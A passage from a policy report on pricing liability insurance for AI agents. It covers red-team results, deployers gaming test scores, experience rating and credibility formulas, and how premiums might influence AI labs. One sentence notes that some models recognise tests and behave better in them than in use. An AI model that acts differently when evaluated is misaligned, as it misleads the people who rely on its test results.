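To interpret a red-teaming result, an insurer needs to know how often the attack succeeds against safe systems. In Kaur's illustration, an attack works 90 percent of the time on unsafe systems and 10 percent of the time on safe ones. If an agent survives it, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the attack also works 85 percent of the time on safe systems, surviving it reduces those odds by only a third. A tester that advertises a high success rate for its attacks may just be using attacks that work on safe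 and unsafe systems alike.

### How a good score can mislead

Once a score affects the premium, deployers have a reason to improve the score without improving the agent. A retailer that knows the test questions can write the answers into the agent's instructions. Gallagher Re warns that developers do something similar when they train models on benchmark material. Testers can limit this by using new tasks in each test, ideally drawn from the deployer's recent conversations.

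A deployer can also run the test several times and submit the best result. Suppose the retailer's agent has a true failure rate of 0.2 percent and the retailer runs five tests of 10,000 conversations each. The tests will find 20 failures on average, but the best of the five will typically find about 15. A premium proportional to that result would be $30,000 instead of $40,000, even though the agent is the same. The insurer should see the test plan before testing starts and receive all the results.

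Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so their scores may be better than their behaviour in use.

Trout and colleagues suggest repeating tests about every quarter, because models, attacks and testing methods change from month to month and results quickly go out of date. According to Risk & Insurance, Gallagher Re put the cost of running one general set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 at just under $5,000. If a test of a deployer's agent cost the same, four a year would cost nearly $20,000. A 20 percent discount would save the lender $20,000 on its $100,000 premium and the retailer $8,000, so the lender would roughly break even and the retailer would be better off skipping the tests. For small deployers that buy a ready-made agent, the vendor could pay for one thorough test and each deployer could add a short test of its own settings.

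Insurers can't examine some models. Mythos, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to vetted partners, prompted Gallagher Re's report. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, quotes the broker's head of cyber security, Ed Pocock: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." This isn't a problem for most deployers, because they can't use a restricted model either. A partner that uses one could let a tester examine its agent if the developer's terms allow it. Independent testers are also getting more access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to embedding outside evaluators in their labs. But there are already tensions over publishing the findings,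 and insurers can base prices only on what evaluators are free to share.

### What cyber insurers learned from false answers

An insurer without test results can ask about procedures instead, such as who approves a new agent and who reviews its work. Cyber insurers relied on such questions for years, and Proeve recalls that about half the applicants who claimed multi-factor authentication hadn't deployed it properly. Some probably believed their answer, because a company can require the extra login step for email but not for the server that attackers use. Insurers started checking the answers only when a wave of ransomware attacks hit in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues report that discounts for excellent security, including multi-factor authentication, can reach 25 percent, so a wrong answer can save an applicant a lot of money.

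If an insurer asks whether a deployer has tested its agent for prompt injection, the deployer could truthfully say yes based on a test run last year, on a different model, before the agent could send payments. The insurer should ask for the test report, with the date, the version tested, the agent's permissions and the number of failures.

Trout and colleagues argue that regular checking works, and cite the gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst quartiles of large cyber insurers. That gap widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. This is weak evidence, because sorting insurers by their results always produces a gap, and the figures don't show how much of the gap came from checking.

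Cyber insurers can also check much of a company's security from outside by scanning its internet connections for weaknesses. Proeve explains that this won't work for agents because an outsider can try to trick a public chatbot but can't see what it has authority to do. The insurer needs access from inside, which customers resist, as they do with telemetry, because the findings could be used against them in a claims dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may be sued. Regulators should limit the use of test findings in claims disputes, as they would for telemetry. Legislators could protect insurers that promptly tell customers what they found.

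### Cover that pays on the test result

Munich Re's aiSure policy, on sale since 2018, pays when a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy or produces discriminatory outputs, so the insurer doesn't have to guess how many errors lead to a claim. Suppose a lender buys a hypothetical policy that pays $50,000 for every percentage point by which its document-reading model falls below 97 percent accuracy. To price this policy, the insurer needs to know only how accuracy is likely to vary. Test results are an obvious rating factor for such a policy, and regulators should allow them with few conditions.

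A policy of this kind doesn't replace liability cover. A model that reads 98 percent of documents correctly can still ruin a borrower by misreading one of the rest, and the policy would pay nothing. When it does pay, the money goes to the lender. The lender also supplies the data and maintains the model, so it could influence the result by choosing which documents to test. The contract has to specify the sample, the scoring method and who does the scoring.

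### Who runs the test

AIUC tests AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and then offers insurance backed by the insurer Beazley. Its first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores, in tests repeated every quarter. ISO 42001, a general standard for managing AI, doesn't mention made-up answers, while AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against them. The study discloses that its lead author and two other contributors work for AIUC.

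AIUC-1's test scores would be more useful for rating than the certificate. If the pass mark were a 1 percent failure rate, agents that failed 0.1 percent and 0.9 percent of the time would hold the same certificate. An insurer that gave both the same discount would ignore a ninefold difference in failure rates.

Proeve objects that a test isn't independent if the insurer runs it. A company that earns money from the policy has a reason to pass the applicant. But an insurer that pays the claims also has a reason to test properly, which an outside auditor may not have. The regulator should therefore ask who bears the losses. AIUC sells its policies on behalf of another insurer, so its incentive to be strict depends on how much it loses when claims are high. In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA,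 AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Accountants have long worked under independence rules, but AIUC still gains if a certified company goes on to buy insurance.

Several states have turned to independent verification organizations, outside bodies that governments approve to assess AI systems. California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set the approval criteria. Companies don't have to use a verifier. The bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Connecticut is planning a pilot with up to five verifiers. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, but these will cover only catastrophic risks, so they will provide little evidence about whether a retailer's chatbot makes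 up refund policies.

Kalkar and colleagues think verifiers should assess a particular version of an AI system in a particular use, and that a finding shouldn't carry over to another setting. That would suit insurers. They also object to letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the verifier.

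They would also bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as US law bars financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends similar limits, along with public registers of conflicts and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits. But Trout and colleagues want the insurer to help customers fix problems between a first and second round of testing. Both aims are reasonable, and they are compatible if the insurer gives the advice and a different firm runs the second test.

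An audit may reduce what an insurer pays in court without making the agent safer. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit, though not conclusive. It could help a careful lender defend itself, but it could also help a borrower's lawyer if it found a fault that the lender ignored, which gives some deployers a reason not to test. Regulators should ask an insurer how much of its audit discount reflects fewer expected injuries and how much reflects a stronger legal defence.

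### When to allow a discount

Regulators should allow evaluation results as a rating factor for liability cover on these conditions:

- The tester examines the deployer's whole system, with its live settings, doing the job the policy covers. The insurer then sets the version relativity to 1.0, because the test already reflects the model.
- The filing defines a failure and gives the insurer's estimate of the share of claims that such failures cause.
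- The tester uses new tasks each time, and the insurer receives every result.
- A firm with no financial interest in the policy runs the test or repeats a sample of it.
- The discount ends after three months without a new test, or as soon as the deployer changes the model, the agent's permissions or its job. The ordinary rate then applies and cover continues.
- The discount is at most 20 percent until claims data support a larger one.

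The 20 percent limit is a judgement. It matches the earlier example, in which halving the tested errors removed a fifth of claims, and it is below the 25 percent that cyber insurers offer for controls with a longer track record. A deployer with a poor result should pay the ordinary rate while it fixes the problem, because deployers would avoid testing if a poor result cost more than no result.

Insurers can check part of the calibration quickly. If the retailer's test was accurate, its live agent should make about 20 serious errors in 10,000 conversations, roughly a week's traffic, and someone can read those conversations and count the errors. Learning how many errors lead to a claim will take years and data from many insurers, because each retailer expects only one claim a decade. Regulators should require the comparison with live conversations before the first renewal, and withdraw the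 discount for any test whose failure rates are far from the real ones.

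## The deployer's own claims and incident record

A retailer that has paid two customers for being misled by its AI agent looks like a worse risk than one that has paid none. Experience rating adjusts a policyholder's premium for its own past losses, and insurers already do a crude version of it when they ask technology companies about prior claims. But AI claims are so rare that two equally careful retailers can easily have different records, so an insurer has to judge how much of the difference is luck.

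### How much weight a record earns

Actuaries give the customer's record a weight called credibility, written Z, which runs from 0 to 1:

Estimated claims = Z × the customer's own record + (1 − Z) × the class average

In *Credibility*, a chapter that actuaries study for their exams, Mahler and Dean (2001) describe a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, when the average driver has 0.2. The best forecast for this driver is between those two rates, and it moves closer to 0.6 as Z, the weight given to the driver's own record, increases.

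A retailer twice the size of the one in the first example has an agent that handles 1 million conversations a year. The insurer therefore expects 0.2 claims a year and charges $80,000 before any adjustment for the retailer's record.

The classical method first asks how many claims a record needs before it deserves full weight. The usual standard is a 90 percent chance that the number of claims falls within 5 percent of what the insurer expects. If claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, that takes:

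(1.645 ÷ 0.05)² = about 1,082 claims

In a normal distribution, 90 percent of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. A customer with fewer than 1,082 claims gets a weight of √(claims ÷ 1,082). The retailer expects 0.6 claims in three years, so its weight is about 2 percent, and it would need about 5,400 years to reach full weight. If the insurer also wants to estimate the total cost of claims, and the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times their average, full weight takes ten times as many claims and the retailer's weight drops below 1 percent.

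A clean record is therefore weak evidence of low risk. Over three years, this retailer has a 55 percent chance of no claims, and a retailer that is twice as risky still has a 30 percent chance. If a class contains equal numbers of both, about 35 percent of the retailers with clean records are the riskier kind.

The classical method is designed to keep premiums stable, so it can give a record less weight than the most accurate forecast would. A second method, named after the actuary Hans Bühlmann, minimises the forecast's error. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the formula:

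Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of years of data. The insurer gets k by dividing the typical year-to-year variance in one customer's claims by the variance in true risk between customers. For claims that arrive at random, the first variance equals the average, 0.2. If the retailers' true claim rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the second variance is 0.01. Then k is 20, and three years of data get a weight of 3 ÷ 23, or 13 percent. The retailer would pay 13 percent less than the class average after no claims, 9 percent more after one and 30 percent more after two.

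That weight depends on how much the retailers in a class differ. If the standard deviation were 0.05, k would be 80 and the weight would be 4 percent. Adding other rating factors lowers the weight, because retailers in the same class are more alike once the insurer has charged for the agent's job, permissions, model and test results. An insurer that adds these factors without recalculating k would charge some customers twice for the same risk.

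Larger deployers earn more weight. The Bühlmann formula can count conversations instead of years, and k is then 20 million conversations:

| Conversations a year | Expected claims in three years | Classical weight | Bühlmann weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.6 | 2% | 13% |
| 10 million | 6 | 7% | 60% |
| 100 million | 60 | 24% | 94% |

The Bühlmann weights are based on the assumption that each conversation's risk is independent. But one fault can affect thousands of conversations with the same agent, so a large deployer's record should get less weight than the last column shows.

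### The formula for workplace injuries

US insurers have used experience rating in workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, since the early twentieth century. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) runs the plan that most states use. In 2019, according to NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020), 740,000 employers qualified for it. The plan gives each of them an experience modification, or mod, which is a relativity based on past losses. Evans (2015), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the National Council on Compensation Insurance's ... Plan*, gives the formula:

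Mod = (Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B) ÷ (E + B)

*A* stands for actual losses and *E* for expected losses. The plan divides each claim at a split point, which was $18,000 in most states in 2021. The part below it is the primary loss (*p*) and the part above it, up to a limit, is the excess loss (*e*). *W* is the weight on excess losses, and *B* is a stabilising amount that pulls the result towards 1.

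NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* works through an employer with these losses, a *W* of 0.14 and a *B* of $47,400:

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Primary losses | $56,172 | $68,584 |
| Excess losses | $120,018 | $31,985 |
| Total | $176,190 | $100,569 |

The mod is $223,677 ÷ $223,590, or 1.00. This employer's losses were 43 percent lower than expected, but it gets no discount because its primary losses were 22 percent higher than expected. For an employer of this size, the formula in effect gives primary losses a weight of 79 percent and excess losses 11 percent. NCCI reasons that the number of accidents is more informative about an employer than the cost of any one. An employer with ten losses of $5,000 therefore gets a much higher mod than one with a single loss of $50,000.

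The same reasoning applies to AI. A lender's agent might make the same false statement about repayment terms to two borrowers, and one might lose $2,000 and the other $2 million.

There is good evidence that mods predict later losses. Evans, who worked at NCCI, describes a test that sorts employers by mod into five equal groups and compares their later losses with their premiums. Applying the mod removed 98 percent of the variance between the groups for policies that began in 2002, but about 92 percent for those that began in 2006. Evans attributes the decline to the split point, which had stayed at $5,000 while the average claim grew. NCCI then raised the split point. An AI plan would also need to update its dollar thresholds regularly.

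NCCI also limits how far a bad record can raise the premium. In Evans's account, the highest possible mod is 1.10 plus about 0.4 for each claim the insurer expected over the period, or about 1.34 for the retailer with 0.6 expected claims. Each claim has a limit too. According to SAIF's *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?*, NCCI planned to set that limit at the 95th percentile of claims involving lost work time. AI insurers have too few claims to calculate such a percentile, so they would have to choose a limit by judgement.

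A state can also require by law that insurers' formulas account for credibility. The Washington Administrative Code's *Experience modification* rule requires the state's formula to consider how credible an employer's losses are, given the volume of its experience. Regulators could use similar wording for AI without setting specific numbers in advance.

### What the AI record contains

AI lawsuits are increasing quickly, but published counts differ. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that Gallagher Re, working with MIT and Testudo, counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI from 2020 to 2025, with filings up 137 percent in the last year. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140 percent. Both totals can be right only if they cover different kinds of lawsuit.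 Nearly a quarter of the suits in the Gallagher Re count alleged patent or copyright infringement, which has little to do with how well a retailer runs its chatbot. Even at 800 suits a year, almost every deployer would have no lawsuits on its record.

Incidents are more common than lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each entry, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It also says that an OECD monitor, which gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages, found 435 in January 2026 alone. Both counts depend heavily on what the press covers, and the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media.

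Neither count measures losses in dollars. Trout and colleagues add that public databases lack the detail insurers need for pricing and often include harms that nobody could sue over. Some entries also have nothing to do with a deployer's mistakes, such as Stanford HAI's example of scams in which criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to get money from his fans.

AI incidents can increase without AI systems becoming riskier to use, because usage is growing too. Trout and colleagues cite an analysis by AIUC in which incidents grew by about 100 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the period, though they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. An insurer has to adjust for usage in the same way for each customer, because a retailer whose traffic triples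 should expect three times as many claims.

Surveys may pick up incidents that never reach the news. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. Some organisations may be much riskier than others, in which case incident records should count for more in pricing. But some organisations may also report more incidents because they look harder for them.

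AI claims vary widely in cost. Air Canada had to pay its misled passenger a few hundred dollars. Trout and colleagues describe a suit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that false statements in Google's AI search results cost it contracts worth tens of millions. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in September 2025 was far larger, but it doesn't indicate what a deployer's claims might cost, because it arose from how a lab obtained its training data. S&P Global describes the settlement as a response to claims that the company had pirated half a million books to train its chatbot.

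### A record of systems no longer in use

A claim can take years to reach a deployer's record. Trout and colleagues note that an agent may keep producing plausible but wrong answers without anyone noticing. Lawsuits often end months or years after the incident, and many end in settlements that never become public.

Workers' compensation premiums reflect an employer's losses only after a long delay, even though most workplace injuries are obvious at once. Insurers have 18 months from the start of a policy to report its losses, and NCCI generally uses policies that began between 21 and 57 months before the new experience mod takes effect. On that schedule, a retailer renewing on January 1, 2027, would pay a premium based on policies that began in January 2023, 2024 and 2025. That record would start before OpenAI released GPT-4 and end more than ten months before the model releases of November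 2026.

Trout and colleagues estimate that a full cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Three years of claims would therefore cover four or five generations of agents, and the newest claim would be at least one generation old.

This undermines the credibility formula, which assumes the customer's risk stays the same from year to year. If the retailer replaced its agent a year ago, only one year of data describes the current one, and the weight falls from 13 percent to 5 percent. Using only recent claims doesn't solve the problem, because a single year contains so few. The retailer has an 82 percent chance of no claims in a year, and a retailer twice as risky has a 67 percent chance.

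An old record can still reveal something about the company's habits. A retailer that let its last agent run for months without checking the answers may do the same with the next one. NCCI makes a similar assumption when it combines the records of businesses under the same majority ownership, on the grounds that the owner is responsible for safety at all of them. But habits are only part of the risk, and the insurer can check many of them directly by asking for test results and logs.

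### Whether experience rating makes firms safer

The best evidence on incentives comes from workplace injuries. A systematic review by Tompa and colleagues (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. But many studies of this question measure injuries by counting claims, which employers can also reduce by discouraging workers from filing them. Harry Arthurs, who reviewed the funding of Ontario's workers' compensation system in 2012, concluded that some employers there were almost certainly suppressing claims.

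NCCI changed its formula to give employers less reason to pay small medical bills themselves and not report them. In most states that use its plan, only 30 percent of a claim counts if it involves medical bills but no lost wages, so a $20,000 claim counts as $6,000.

AI deployers would have the same reason not to report small claims. With k at 20, one claim moves the retailer's premium from 13 percent below the class average to 9 percent above it. On a base of $80,000, the increase is about $17,400 a year, or $52,000 over the three years the claim stays on the record. Leaving aside any deductible, the retailer would save money by paying any claim under $52,000 itself without reporting it. This may suit the customer, who gets paid quickly, but it hides a fault that might be misleading hundreds of other people, especially if the retailer pays only on condition that the customer keeps quiet.

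Medical malpractice insurance is a closer match for AI because claims are rare, slow and expensive. US insurers set doctors' premiums mainly by specialty and location, and people have argued for decades about whether a doctor's own claims should count for more. Studdert and colleagues (2016) found that about 1 percent of US doctors accounted for 32 percent of paid claims over ten years. Doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one. Opponents reply that many negligent injuries never lead to a claim, that some claims involve no negligence, and that doctors might avoid difficult patients to protect their records. Several claims against the same doctor are reason enough to charge more, but one claim or none is weak evidence of most doctors' risk.

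Anaesthetists had more success when insurers rewarded specific precautions. From the 1970s, according to Trout and colleagues, the anaesthetists' professional society and malpractice insurers studied past claims together to learn what went wrong. Insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the safer practices. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, though better equipment and drugs probably contributed as well. Any doctor could adopt the precautions without waiting years to build up a clean record. AI insurers could also pool their claims data to find out which precautions work, then offer discounts for adopting them.

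### Which parts of a track record should count

A deployer's track record contains four kinds of evidence, and only two of them should affect its premium:

| Evidence | Main weakness | Effect on the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Paid claims | Rare and late | Limited discount or surcharge |
| Reported incidents without a claim | Depend on how hard the deployer looks | None |
| Near misses | May show that safeguards work | None |
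| How the deployer responded | Easy to exaggerate without dated records | Smaller surcharge |

Paid claims are the easiest part of a deployer's record to verify, because the current or previous insurer paid them. Insurers should count a claim only after paying it, since anyone can file a lawsuit. They should also count claims without considering their cost, which is largely a matter of luck. When a fault in a shared model causes claims at many customers on the same day, those claims should stay off individual records, because they don't show which deployers are careless. If a deployer failed to install a fix in time, the insurer can charge for that separately.

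Incidents that cause harm but no claim are more common than claims, so in theory they contain more information. But the insurer usually learns of them from the deployer. If each report raised the premium, deployers would report less and might stop looking for incidents, and the worst-monitored agents would appear the safest. Regulators should therefore bar surcharges for incidents that deployers report themselves, as one of several protections firms need to report honestly.

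Near misses are as ambiguous as override rates. Suppose a lender's reviewers stop 40 bad loan approvals in a month. Planted errors are still a better check on the reviewers than that count is, but the insurer can use the 40 cases to design the next test of the agent.

How a deployer responds to a failure is the most useful part of the record, because the response changes the risk the insurer is about to cover. Suppose two retailers' agents each invent a refund policy. One retailer switches its agent off within an hour, contacts the affected customers, adds a filter and passes an independent test for the same fault. The other apologises to the customer who sued and changes nothing. Both have one claim, but the first has largely fixed what caused it. Insurers should judge the response by timestamps and test reports, because companies' own ratings are a poor guide. Stanford HAI reports that,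 among organisations that had incidents, the share rating their own response "excellent" fell from 28 percent in 2024 to 18 percent in 2025. The drop could reflect worse responses or more honest answers.

Regulators should allow the claims record as a rating factor but limit its relativity to between 0.9 and 1.25 for any deployer with fewer than one expected claim in three years. With k at 20, the retailer would get 0.9 after no claims, 1.09 after one and 1.25 after two or more. In this example, the limits barely change the insurer's total premium, because the smaller discounts for clean records roughly offset the lower surcharges for bad ones. If an independent test shows that the deployer has fixed the cause of a claim, the insurer should halve any surcharge. The claims record can count for more with larger deployers, provided the insurer files its value of k and explains how it allows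 for changes to the agent.

Very small claims should not count. The threshold should be at least as high as the extra premium from one claim, so a deployer never saves money by hiding a claim. Under these limits, one claim costs the retailer about $45,000 over three years, so a threshold of $50,000 would be enough. The insurer loses some information about frequent small errors, but it can get that from tests and reading a sample of live conversations. The insurer also has to compare the deployer's record with the expected number of claims above the threshold, or every deployer will look better than average.

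A new company has no years of data, so Z is zero and it pays the class average. NCCI likewise gives a new employer a mod of 1.00. On the retailer's $80,000 premium, a newcomer would pay at most $8,000 a year more than an established competitor with no claims. The record should follow whoever owns and controls the business, so that a company with a bad record can't get the class average by moving its agent into a new subsidiary.

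## Whether claims-based premiums would change what AI labs do

A retailer whose agent misleads customers can add a filter or pass more conversations to staff, but only the lab can retrain the model, and the lab doesn't pay the retailer's premium. Insurance could still influence the lab if the lab buys its own cover and pays more after claims, or if deployers pay more to insure agents built on a riskier model and switch to a model from a safer lab.

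### What labs insure and what they pay for themselves

OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report that Insurance Journal summarised in October 2025. One of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in lawsuits. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) puts the amount OpenAI had raised from investors at $60 billion, and $300 million is 0.5 percent of that.

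Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was five times as large as OpenAI's reported cover. CSIS describes it as paid from Anthropic's balance sheet, while *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for it. Insurers may have contributed, but Anthropic paid at least part of the cost and could afford to do so. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* noted that the sum was less than 1 percent of the company's valuation. Another commentator told Fortune (2025) that $3,000 per work was manageable for a firm as valuable as Anthropic but might be harder for smaller ones.

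Labs can also insure themselves through captives, as Microsoft, Meta and Google already do for some risks. A captive creates no moral hazard, because the corporate group still bears its own losses. But it doesn't bring in an outsider who might demand better safeguards or charge more after a claim. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer can apply outside pressure by raising its price or refusing to renew.

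### A discount worth an hour's revenue

The price of OpenAI's cover isn't public, so this estimate assumes 5 to 10 percent of the limit, or $15 million to $30 million a year, which is probably too high. Trout (2025) puts ordinary professional liability cover for technology firms at 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He heard quotes of about 6 to 10 percent only when he asked insurers about covering labs for catastrophes.

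A 30 percent discount for a good record would then save the lab $4.5 million to $9 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion ($16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which is $7.7 million an hour. So the discount is worth about an hour's revenue. Larger policies would make it more noticeable:

| Limit | Premium at 10% | 30% discount | Equivalent revenue |
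|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $30 million | $9 million | 70 minutes |
| $2 billion | $200 million | $60 million | 8 hours |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $600 million | 3 days |

The last row is hypothetical. Trout thinks $20 billion is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for any one company.

Comparing the discount with revenue shows whether a lab's managers are likely to notice it, but whether it changes a decision depends on what the precaution costs. A lab should accept a $9 million discount in return for $5 million of extra outside testing, however large its revenue. But the discount can't pay for a long delay. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft. The company warned investors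 that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Losing just 1 percent of one month's revenue to a pause would cost $57 million, more than six times the largest discount on a $300 million policy.

The losses a lab hasn't insured give it a stronger incentive than the premium does. Suppose a lab with $300 million of cover faces a possible $1.5 billion judgment, and a precaution reduces the chance of it by one percentage point a year. The insurer's expected claims fall by $3 million and the lab's own expected losses fall by $12 million. Even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, the premium would provide only a fifth of the lab's financial incentive to take the precaution. Buying more cover would increase the insurer's share, but more of the incentive would then depend on the insurer noticing the precaution and pricing it correctly.

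Basing the premium on past claims weakens the signal further, because a lab has few large claims and they arrive after it has replaced the model that caused them. If an insurer added 25 percent to a $30 million annual premium for three years after a $1.5 billion loss, the surcharge would total $22.5 million, or 1.5 percent of the loss the lab had already suffered.

Losing cover could hurt a lab more. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses, and CSIS notes that business customers routinely turn away suppliers who can't prove they are insured. Losing even 1 percent of its revenue for lack of an insurance certificate would cost a lab $170 million a quarter. An insurer therefore has more influence over a lab when it makes a safeguard a condition of cover than when it offers a discount for it. That influence disappears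 if another insurer will cover the lab without the safeguard, or if customers accept a certificate from the lab's captive insurer.

### When deployers pay more for a riskier model

Deployers could pressure a lab by switching to another model. In this invented example, the retailer and the lender each spend $150,000 a year on a model in the higher-risk version class, which has a relativity of 1.25. A model in the lower-risk class, which has a relativity of 0.8, costs 10 percent more to use. Switching to it costs $60,000 in engineering time, because staff have to rewrite the agent's instructions and retest it.

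| Invented example | Retailer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Premium with the riskier model | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| Premium with the safer model | $32,000 | $80,000 |
| Saving on insurance | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Extra spending on the safer model | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Net saving per year | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Time to recover the cost of moving | 20 years | 2 years |

The retailer will keep its current model, and the lender probably will too, since it may have to change models again within two years. But when a provider retires a model, every deployer using it has to rewrite and retest anyway. The $60,000 is then the same whichever replacement it chooses, so $30,000 a year could determine the lender's choice. Insurers should therefore tell customers the relativity of each available model before they choose, not only at renewal.

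The lab that sells the riskier model could keep its customers by cutting its price. A 12 percent cut would give the retailer back the whole $18,000. The model would be no safer, but the lab would now be paying for the extra risk. If it had 10,000 such customers, the cut would cost it $180 million a year, so some labs might prefer to fix the model.

The indirect route could therefore matter more than the direct one. If just 60 deployers of this size left, the lab would lose $9 million in sales, as much as the largest discount on its own $300 million policy. Lost sales would show up quickly, and sales staff would ask why customers were leaving, though lost sales aren't the same as lost profit.

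Today, very few deployers would see the price difference. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still silent cover, which they call unpriced. The premium for that cover therefore doesn't depend on which model the customer uses. If 10,000 businesses build agents on the riskier model, 5 percent of them buy explicit AI cover, and one in ten of those switches because of the premium, the lab loses 50 customers and $7.5 million. If insurers set the classes from claims alone, the price difference may appear only after the model has been withdrawn.

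### What vendor contracts do to the incentive

Contracts between labs and deployers often limit what the lab has to pay when a fault in its model causes a loss. Suppose the lender's contract caps the lab's liability at one year's fees, $150,000, and a fault in the model causes the lender a $2 million loss. The lab pays 7.5 percent of the loss, and the lender and its insurer pay the rest.

This changes which precautions the lab will take. If five lenders a year suffer such a loss, the total is $10 million, and the lab's share is $750,000. A fix that costs the lab $1 million a year and prevents all five losses is clearly worthwhile overall, but the lab would lose $250,000 by making it. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue the lab, which lawyers call subrogation, but it gets no more than the customer had, so the cap limits the insurer too. The lab's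 remaining incentive to make the fix is the chance that the five lenders will leave if their premiums rise.

Caps may not hold in every case. In a prospectus seen by Reuters, Anthropic warns investors that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents (*Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company*, 2026). It adds that its contractual caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Sellers notes that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without a limit.

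A contract also doesn't bind a borrower who never signed it. She can sue the lab directly, but she has to show that the lab is liable. Almazora reports that, according to Anthropic, courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much liability the company carries. If courts treated models as products and made labs strictly liable for defects, the lab would bear more of the $10 million.

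Making labs liable for more could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. The tort scholar Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract posted by Robinette, that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own policy, such as health insurance, already covers. Customers end up paying for both policies through higher prices, so they lose from strict liability if the extra insurance costs them more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is strongest for physical injuries, since a borrower misled about repayment terms, for example, rarely has her own insurance against the loss.

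Insurers could put some pressure back on labs by treating the vendor contract as a rating factor. Suppose faults in the model cause a quarter of the lender's expected claims. If the lab agreed to pay for those faults in full, the insurer could recover up to a quarter of its claims costs, which would justify a relativity of about 0.8 after legal expenses. Anyone can verify the factor by reading the contract. Regulators should allow it, because a lab that accepts liability for its model's faults could then offer customers lower insurance premiums as well as a lower price.

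### Whether cyber insurance made anyone more secure

Cyber insurers have spent more than two decades trying to price a fast-changing technical risk. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say they think insurers did little to reduce that risk. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers also learned little from questionnaires about how secure a customer was, so they mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. As a result, a company that spent more on security often got no reward. An insurer that asked for a more thorough assessment risked losing the customer to one that didn't.

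Insurers also had trouble learning which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers hire to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the other side could use it in court. They argue that, as a result, insurers helped customers limit their liability without making attacks less likely. They expect the same with AI agents and chatbots, but not with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

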